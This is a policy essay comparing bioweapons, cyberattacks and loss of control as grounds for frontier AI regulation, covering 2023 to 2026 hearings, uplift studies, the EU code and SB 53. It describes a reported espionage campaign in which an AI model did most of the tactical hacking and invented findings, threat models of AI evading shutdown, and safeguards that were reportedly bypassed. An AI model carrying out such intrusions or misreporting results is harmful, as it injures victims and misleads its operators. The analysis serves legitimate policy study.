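# Should cyberattacks or loss of control, rather than bioweapons, justify frontier AI regulation?

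## Why bioweapons came first, and the claim that they stand in for loss of control (2023 to mid-2025)

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, trained at great cost by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier regulation places legal duties on these companies, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting the results to a government, admitting outside auditors or holding back a release. Proponents have to name the harm these duties would prevent, and since 2023 they have usually named biological weapons. Some writers think this stands in for a deeper worry that people will lose control of AI systems. Others would rather base the case on cyberattacks, which have already happened, or directly on loss of control.

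### Three threats and four tests

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and how bad it could get. In the biological threat model (biorisk), a person with a grudge and little training asks a chatbot how to make and spread a pathogen, and gets the help an experienced virologist could have given. In cyber offense, a criminal group uses an AI model to search a hospital's network for weaknesses and breaks in through one of them. Loss of control doesn't require a malicious person. A company gives an AI system a long task, the system pursues an aim nobody intended (misalignment), and staff find they can't correct it or shut it down.

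People who compare these threats tend to ask the same four questions. Has the harm happened (track record)? How bad is the worst plausible case (severity)? Can a test show when a model has become dangerous (measurability)? And would duties on AI developers reduce the harm better than other measures, such as controls on laboratory supplies (regulatory fit)?

In 2023, biological attacks had hardly any track record, but their worst case was dreadful. The best-known attempts were by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Christina Emilie Sørensen's *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (2026) recounts that the cult attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and that all of them failed even though it had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. To illustrate the worst case, Holden Karnofsky, a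 co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used Covid-19, which caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Most of the argument up to 2025 was about the open questions of whether the biological threat could be measured and whether it suited regulation.

### How biology came to lead

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate hearing for a "combination of licensing and testing requirements" on models above some threshold of capability. Biology was not the obvious leading reason for such rules. CNN (2023) reported that Altman counted the manipulation of voters among the greatest concerns. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capability should trigger the rules, Altman named persuasion first, then added that a model "that could help create novel biological agents would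 be a great threshold" (The Washington Times, 2023). In the US Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Dick Durbin puzzles over large companies that "plead with us to regulate them", and Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules.

Two months later, the emphasis had shifted. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Dario Amodei (2023), Anthropic's CEO, told senators on the company's behalf that AI's dangers fall into three periods. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, AI might become good enough at science for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. In the longer term, people might fail to control highly autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

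The biological claim rested on six months of work with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in making a weapon require knowledge that can't be found through search engines or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would supply all of it within two or three years. Anthropic published no data, though Amodei offered senators private briefings. He proposed mandatory tests during training and before release, giving priority to biological and other national-security misuse because of "the mix of imminence and severity of threat". The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties shared the concern.

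That October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biology had this stricter threshold, but the order covered several kinds of threat. Its definition of a dangerous model, which Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, included help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "powerful offensive cyber operations", and "the evasion of human control or oversight". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

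### The early critics

Nobody outside the companies could check much of the evidence, and critics soon noticed. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up the biorisk citations in a well-regarded policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. 1a3orn argued that such evidence must show that the model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking it is a real obstacle to making a weapon. For example, knowing how an atomic bomb works is of little use without refined uranium, so governments restrict access to uranium rather than to physics textbooks.

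The citations failed that standard. Many led back to a single experiment by Soice and colleagues (2023), in which small groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and described ways to obtain them. But no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show what the chatbots had added. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's findings more than zero evidence, but not a basis for law, because outsiders could not see the experiments behind them.

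The essay overstated one point. Readers replied that the policy paper did not call for a ban on existing open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). The paper asked developers to assess each model and be willing to keep it closed, and a footnote disclaimed any view that current models were too risky. But 1a3orn was right about the missing control group, and later studies added one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) collected their results on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had.

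| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet alone | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45, of mixed expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 (GPT-4) | 50 biology PhDs, 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 (Claude 3) | Not given | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

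Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. They added that planning is only an early stage of an attack, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. No study had yet linked better information to success at the later stages. They wanted research on the whole process before governments mandated tests of uncertain validity.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had already argued against regulating early. Its paper *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) described an "about-face" by the experts and treated it as a warning against doing so. The studies don't support so strong a conclusion. Amodei had said in 2023 that the models of the day were unreliable helpers. His forecast was for 2025 or 2026, so experiments on GPT-4 could not refute it. A null result from 45 people writing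 plans on paper is also weak evidence that no effect exists. The studies did undermine looser claims in 2023 that chatbots had already made bioterrorism easy.

The main reply to the critics was that a model provides more than the facts in a library. A beginner in a laboratory mostly needs someone to ask when an experiment goes wrong. Karnofsky described the danger as a "virtual substitute for an expert adviser" that can look at a photograph of work in progress and diagnose the fault, at any hour and for almost nothing. Only a small share of people have such expertise, and fewer still want to use it to kill. A cheap adviser would remove the first limit by making the expertise widely available.

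In the discussion beneath *Propaganda or Science*, one reader argued that anyone who expects open models to help cure cancer should, to be consistent, expect them to help with pathogens too. A defender of open models agreed, but replied that paper and electric light also help in a weapons laboratory, and nobody would ban those. The defender wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with everything else. Another reader thought it was better to compare how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. That comparison seems to matter most, and none of the experiments in the table addressed it.

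*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that by April 2025 OpenAI had changed its assessment and judged its models to be approaching "high risk", the level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices with bioweapons. Both companies were judging their own products, partly as a precaution, and evidence from 2026 would complicate their judgements. Still, the judgements came close to the date Amodei had given and made ITIF's lesson look premature.

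Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in *AI Biorisk* (2024) that AI is "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target", an objection that better experiments could not settle. He argued that software spreads like knowledge and gets cheaper, citing a model for designing mRNA sequences that cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. He added that thresholds based on computing power go out of date as methods improve, and that terrorists would not comply with requirements to report to the Department of Commerce. DNA synthesis machines and automated laboratories, by contrast, are physical and have few suppliers. Ball wanted governments to screen DNA orders, control exports of the equipment, and require laboratories that take remote instructions to verify their customers' identities. *AI and Biorisk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise warned that focusing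 on AI alone could draw effort away from gaps in ordinary biosecurity.

The remark about terrorists fails as an objection because the duties would fall on the developer whose product the terrorist wants to use. Ball's case is much stronger when applied to open-weight models, since no duty on a developer can recall a capable model once it is on the internet. Biology therefore gave frontier regulation only partial support on regulatory fit. Ball later called for audits of frontier developers on other grounds.

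### The proxy claim

Biology led the case for regulation even though the evidence was this contestable. One explanation, the proxy claim, is that people argue from biorisk in public as a stand-in for their worries about misalignment and loss of control. Writers who make this claim may mean quite different things by it.

The harshest version of the claim is that biorisk is a pretext, a danger its advocates do not much believe in. 1a3orn came nearest to stating it. Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups in the chain of citations. It gave about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two authors of the student experiment worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The funder may have wanted the truth and got badly designed studies, or it may have wanted science "good enough to include in a policy paper as a footnote", to support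 a ban on open-source AI that it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between. Even the second explanation concerns open-source AI, not loss of control.

A common funder may explain why a set of papers lean the same way, but it doesn't show what anyone believed. No public document or admission from these years shows an advocate treating biorisk as a sham. The companies' conduct also suggests that the concern wasn't a pretext. OpenAI ran a controlled experiment that could have weakened the argument, and published the null result. Anthropic retrained its models to refuse dangerous biological requests, which costs money and annoys legitimate researchers.

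Many people in the field did fear loss of control more than bioweapons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, though the interviewer found more disagreement with that view than expected. But someone who fears loss of control more can also fear bioweapons, and can lead with bioweapons because an audience will act on that risk.

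In the milder version of this claim, advocates sincerely worry about bioweapons, and emphasize them because officials understand the risk and evaluators can test for it. Amodei, a central figure, openly described such a strategy to the senators he was trying to persuade. His written testimony said the long-term risks are abstract and distant and therefore hard to make policy about, so "it may be best to approach them indirectly by addressing more imminent risks", which would "serve as practice for them". The same testimony suggested testing whether autonomous systems could escape control.

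A second admission comes from Orpheus, who was less senior. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023) describes some 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, when Orpheus worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Orpheus "typically didn't emphasize loss of control" but listed it among several threats, and says "I didn't hide it". The culture among AI policy people in Washington seemed to Orpheus to discourage directness, and Orpheus would stress loss of control more next time. Orpheus does not say that biology took its place; the pitch was "global security risks" in general. The caution also seems to have been partly misplaced. Orpheus had expected staffers to scoff at talk of extinction but found many of them open to it, and some already worried about machines out of science fiction.

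Beyond these two, explicit statements are few, and the rest is inference from what people chose to write about. Karnofsky used chemical and biological weapons as the worked example for "if-then commitments", promises to put safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated capability, and said he wanted a relatively clear example. A later Carnegie Endowment (2024) piece on such trigger capabilities listed a link to "a plausible threat model" as its first criterion. Sørensen says outright that convenience shapes the discussion, but only about threats within biology. On this account, the untrained attacker dominates because that scenario is "tractable and legible to the public at large", while the trained scientist, whom AI helps more, gets less attention.

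Karnofsky described the ideal test of bioweapons risk, in which novices with and without a model try to produce and release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers could approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless organism, at some expense, but most instead asked models questions about biology and chemistry. Because answering these questions is easier than making and releasing a weapon, a model that fails is probably safe, but passing shows little about whether a model is dangerous. Bioweapons risk was therefore easier to measure than other risks in 2023, when models still failed, but this advantage shrank as they improved.

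The remaining version, which makes no claim about motive, is that biorisk justifies the same rules that loss of control would, so legislators need not decide between them. It rests on Karnofsky's point that different kinds of threats often "call for similar risk mitigations", such as tight protection of a model's weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. This protection keeps thieves from taking a model and would also make it harder for the model to copy itself out. Requiring developers to test models before release, and to let outsiders check the tests, can also address both risks.

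Other measures against bioweapons do little to prevent loss of control. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens protects against misuse by its users, but does little about a model that acts on its own aims, perhaps inside the company before any release. DNA screening, which Ball preferred, is relevant to loss of control only if an AI system itself turned to biology. A law based on biorisk alone would therefore leave out some of the measures that people worried about loss of control most want, and would be vulnerable to repeal if the evidence of biorisk weakened. By early 2025, some people sympathetic to AI safety thought it was politically risky to present everything as one package. Anton Leicht's essay *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (February 2025) argued that a more varied set of organisations and ideas "could take more chances and be less strategically vulnerable".

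### The laws of 2025 name several threats

Legislators addressed several threats. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, the worry Altman had begun with in 2023. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

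California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If a gang closely directs a model through a cyberattack, the attack falls outside that last clause, however costly it is.

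## Anthropic's espionage report and the first case for cyber (November 2025 to March 2026)

Legislators had listed cyberattacks among the dangers of frontier AI, but in mid-2025 there was little public evidence that AI had changed cyberattacks much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting in Washington that July, where about fifty experts broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental. Phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws still worked and made money, so criminals had little reason to replace them. Four months later, Anthropic published a case that seemed to contradict this view.

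### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

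The group had built a system around Claude Code, the tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run software. People picked the targets. Claude surveyed each target's network, looked for weaknesses and tested them, and a person then read its findings and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude worked out which systems the stolen passwords opened, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A person made the final decision about what to take. Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, and another in which Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

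Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests it received. Thousands of requests arrived, at peak several per second, a rate no human team could match. Claude had also taken in far more data than it put out as text, which suggested it was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. The web summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

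The inference still holds after the correction, since nobody can type several requests per second either. But the speed shows only that software sent the requests, not how much of the difficult work Claude did. Any percentage depends on what one counts. The operators' share of the time spent in the two sequences above was about 3 to 5%. But they also chose the targets and approved each break-in, so their share by importance was arguably much more than 10 to 20%. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. The estimate is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

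Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham added that the campaign used no technique new to security specialists.

### The argument for regulation

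Advocates of frontier regulation could now cite a real attacker and documented harm, whereas the biological case had relied on students and volunteers writing plans. The attack also seemed to illustrate two worries, because spies had misused the model and the model had worked for hours with little direction.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on the day the report came out that AI would "destroy us" unless the country made regulating it "a national priority tomorrow", as Common Dreams reported. He named no particular rule, and he had wanted regulation before he read about GTG-1002. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, had profiled him that August as a critic who accused AI companies of risking mass job loss and social upheaval. Murphy later joined a bill, announced by his office, to cancel President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the California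 state senator behind SB 53, had complained in November that the industry, except for Anthropic, still wanted a federal ban on state rules with no federal rules in their place.

Other politicians took the case seriously but did not agree on how to respond. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, asked the National Cyber Director for "a robust response" from federal agencies, which places no duty on developers. At the House hearing in December, Representative Seth Magaziner asked witnesses whether the country needed baseline standards for commercial AI products. Google's Royal Hansen answered by describing the company's voluntary security framework. Representative Morgan Luttrell doubted that Congress could regulate the technology at all, because "it is too fast".

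Graham did ask Congress to put pre-release government testing into law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, was already testing Anthropic's models this way under a voluntary agreement. The Federation of American Scientists listed compulsory pre-release evaluations for cyber risk, independent audits and standard disclosures to the government as options for discussion. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think-tank memo on the case, called for evaluations by developers, government agencies and outside testers under realistic conditions.

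People had already proposed most of these duties on biological grounds. Egan and Nie (2026) made a more distinctive proposal in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*. They pointed out that the US government has no systematic way to learn whether a cyberattack depended on new AI abilities. Anthropic had caught GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's own service. Egan and Nie proposed an AI Security Review Board, with full-time experts and the power to demand evidence, to investigate incidents and publish its findings. Their model was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had exposed Microsoft's errors after a Chinese breach in 2023. That board had no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. A review board needs incidents to investigate, and so far there have been AI incidents of this kind in cyber but not in biology.

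### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the affair "a marketing stunt". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described a "hybrid model", in which the AI carried out tasks under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could be similarly efficient.

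A second complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic published none and didn't name the hacking tools the group had used. The Stack quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who noted that the report also left out what the attackers took and who was still at risk. Graham told Congress in December that Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies. That may have helped the partners, but it didn't resolve the public dispute.

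The missing evidence is the more serious of the two complaints. Tentler based his disbelief on his own experience with the models, whereas GTG-1002 had built an elaborate system around Claude. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the House hearing about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. That authorised test shows what such systems could do, but it isn't evidence of what GTG-1002 did. There was also separate evidence that Chinese groups used AI. The Stack noted that in October the security firm Volexity had published a report, with indicators, on a group that it believed was linked to China and was using language models. Volexity's reasons included the group's "nonsensical decisions".

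Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motive, telling Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are supposed to bind. LeCun said Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta had released open-weight models and stood to lose from such rules. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* set his remarks beside a similar charge by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks wrote this on 14 October. He was answering a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and complaining about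 state regulation, a month before GTG-1002 was made public.

LeCun's charge has some basis. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* observes that hackers who switch to open models will work with little or no oversight. Someone who accepts that could easily come to favour limits on releasing open models, which would benefit a company that sells closed ones. But the November report didn't ask for such limits. It recommended better detection, sharing threat information and stronger safeguards, and it disclosed that Anthropic's own safeguards had failed to prevent the break-ins. The laws Graham requested in December would also bind Anthropic, although a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small rival. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want someone else to examine its records, but it isn't evidence that the attack didn't happen.

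Even if the sceptics are right and Claude did half the work or less, Anthropic still reported that a state-backed group used a commercial model to break into several organisations, and that the company took up to two weeks to notice after the first confirmed hostile activity. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial" and that the worrying part was how far the AI coordinated them. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was probably overstated but was still concerned, since ready-made AI tools make spying easier. The dispute over the percentage also supports Egan and Nie's case, because only Anthropic held the full records and an investigator with legal powers could have examined them.

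The report offers much less support for fears about loss of control. Claude carried out long tasks with little direction, but it was pursuing its users' aims, and they could halt it at each stage. Its fabrications were errors, and Anthropic presented no evidence of a hidden goal behind them. The campaign also wouldn't easily count as a catastrophe under SB 53. IAPS described its impact as unknown, and because people approved each major step, the law's clause on cyberattacks probably wouldn't cover it.

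It is also unclear whether regulating AI developers is the best way to reduce successful attacks. IAPS noted that the AI exploited existing security gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and recommended that important targets get basic security right. Many organisations fall well short of that. Coates cited Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of known flaws in a median of five days. This reasoning resembles Dean Ball's argument that governments should regulate DNA synthesis before they regulate models. Anthropic itself raised a further difficulty with cyber, which is that the skill attackers use to find flaws also helps defenders find and repair them.

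### The reply from biology

People who keep biology first can accept everything in Anthropic's report, because their argument is about severity. Cyberattacks happen constantly, and victims usually recover from them. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but there is no good estimate of how many. A pandemic can kill millions, as Covid-19 did. Amodei, whose company had published the report, still gave biology great weight in an essay in early 2026. He wrote that if many malicious people had "an easy way to kill millions", sooner or later one of them would use it.

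The evidence on biology had also changed since the null results of 2024. In spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, in which candidates see a description or photograph of a failed experiment and must identify what went wrong. A question may offer ten possible answers, several of them correct, and candidates earn the mark only if they find all the correct ones. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that human experts scored 22% on questions from their own specialities, teams of experts about 40%, and the best AI model about 45% (Wiblin, 2026). The results suggest that models have a lot of the practical laboratory knowledge that critics had long said chatbots lacked. Moulange acknowledged that the test can't measure physical skills, such as how to hold a pipette.

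Novices need the physical part too, which may be why a later trial found so little benefit. In February 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* described an experiment by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks. Some had a leading AI model from mid-2025 and the others had the internet without AI. Only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. In December 2025, OpenAI had described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The trial suggests that high test scores are a poor guide to what beginners can achieve, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim because it used older models.

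Moulange answers that researchers have spent too long on novices. He expects AI to be most helpful to people who have real skill but can't yet do everything themselves. He cites Anthropic's own studies of biologists with PhDs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help with weapons-relevant tasks, Claude Opus 4 gave them meaningful help, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they came close to a threshold that Anthropic had defined in advance as critical. If he is right, the 2023 debate was wrong to focus mainly on untrained attackers.

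Trained people have had the opportunity to carry out biological attacks for decades, though, and almost none have. Transformer noted that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences. Yet Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The laboratory specialists she interviewed said such attacks are rare because biological weapons are hard to make and the attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks suit almost any practical aim better, and AI makes planning those easier too.

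This reasoning works for attackers who want something specific, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants as many deaths as possible. The number of such people who also have the means is very uncertain. Two specialists whom Olvera consulted estimated how many people in American universities could misuse a viral genome. One put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 and the other at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the laboratory work is and whether colleagues would notice. If AI made that stage easier, the true number could move from the lower estimate towards the higher one.

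### Frequency against severity

Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2% and expected it to rise significantly in later years. He considered this consistent with a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts. The figure is a judgement, since there is no record of such events to count. One way to compare this risk with the more frequent harm from cyberattacks is to use expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do.

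The calculation needs four assumptions, and only the first comes from a source:

- The chance of an AI-enabled pandemic is 1% a year, the bottom of Moulange's range.
- Such a pandemic would kill 1 million people, far fewer than Covid-19 did.
- AI-enabled cyberattacks cause 100 fatal incidents every year, for example by shutting down hospitals.
- Each fatal incident kills ten people.

The cyber figures are deliberately pessimistic, since Anthropic linked no deaths to GTG-1002. Even so, the expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year from the pandemic and 100 × 10 = 1,000 from cyberattacks. The pandemic's expected toll is ten times higher even though a pandemic of this kind has never happened and the cyberattacks happen every few days. The result is sensitive to the inputs, however.

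| Change to the assumptions | Expected pandemic deaths per year | Expected cyber deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic chance is 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic chance is 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cyber also has a 1% yearly chance of an infrastructure attack that kills 1 million | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The last row shows why it matters that the maximum harm from a cyberattack is unclear. If a cyberattack could kill as many people as a pandemic, the case for focusing on bioweapons would lose its advantage. Counting only deaths also favours that case, because it gives no weight to theft, spying or disruption, the only harms GTG-1002 is known for.

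Past experience is not yet enough to distinguish between the rows. If the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic had been 1% in each of the last three years, the probability of seeing none would be about 97%. At 0.1% a year it would be 99.7%, so three years without one barely favour the lower figure. For cyberattacks, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer, there is a "huge sample size" of successes and failures to learn from. She put the number of biological attacks in history at fewer than a couple of dozen. The long record of cyberattacks makes the cyber estimate more reliable, but it has no bearing on whether the pandemic estimate is higher.

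A legislator also has to ask how much of each harm a duty on AI developers would prevent. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biorisk has nothing to do with AI. The obvious example is DNA screening, which no American law required in February 2026. If testing and monitoring by developers prevented 5% of the pandemic deaths in the first row and half of the cyber deaths (both percentages are invented), the same duties would save 500 lives a year from each threat, even though the pandemic threat is ten times as large.

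## Cyber capability moves governments to act (April to December 2026)

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 led to hearings and letters from senators, but no new federal requirements for AI developers. The federal government changed course five months later in response to Claude Mythos, a model with no known victims. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. According to *After Mythos*, an analysis by the advocacy group ARI, it found flaws in major software that were unknown to the software's makers, including bugs that had survived decades of review. Within days of the announcement, senior financial officials called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the model.

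Anthropic held Mythos back from the public and gave a preview to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks found and patched flaws this way. According to ARI, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the model's skill hadn't come from special training in hacking. It was one of many improvements over earlier models, so other companies pursuing general improvements could expect to reach the same point.

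### From voluntary review to a forced shutdown

The Trump administration had been hostile to such concerns. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. By early May 2026 officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly for security reasons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, as Anthropic already did.

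Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the review he wanted to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, told Fox Business that "an FDA for AI" could make the country lose its lead of only six to nine months (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

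The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls a model that scores above a threshold a "covered frontier model". Developers may share such a model with the government up to 30 days before release. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order's statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

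President Biden's 2023 order used computing power as its trigger and named several dangers, whereas Trump's used measured ability and named one. Measuring ability directly is an improvement, since computing thresholds go out of date. But outsiders can't examine a classified test, so they can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. In 2023, 1a3orn made much the same complaint about Anthropic's unpublished biological evidence.

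Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government took a far more forceful step. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against hacking, but Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around them, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The directive didn't order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government also barred the release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears,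 and lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month.

The legal basis was doubtful. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) explains that the government relied on export-control law, although a foreigner who queries a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive and that Congress must clearly approve a step of such importance. The factual basis was also unclear. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other models already on the market posed the same risks. Nobody has published an independent check of Amazon's finding.

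On 22 June, during the shutdown, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence partners) jointly warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported. The agencies were advising governments and businesses about coming threats, and they placed no duty on AI developers.

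| Date in 2026 | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
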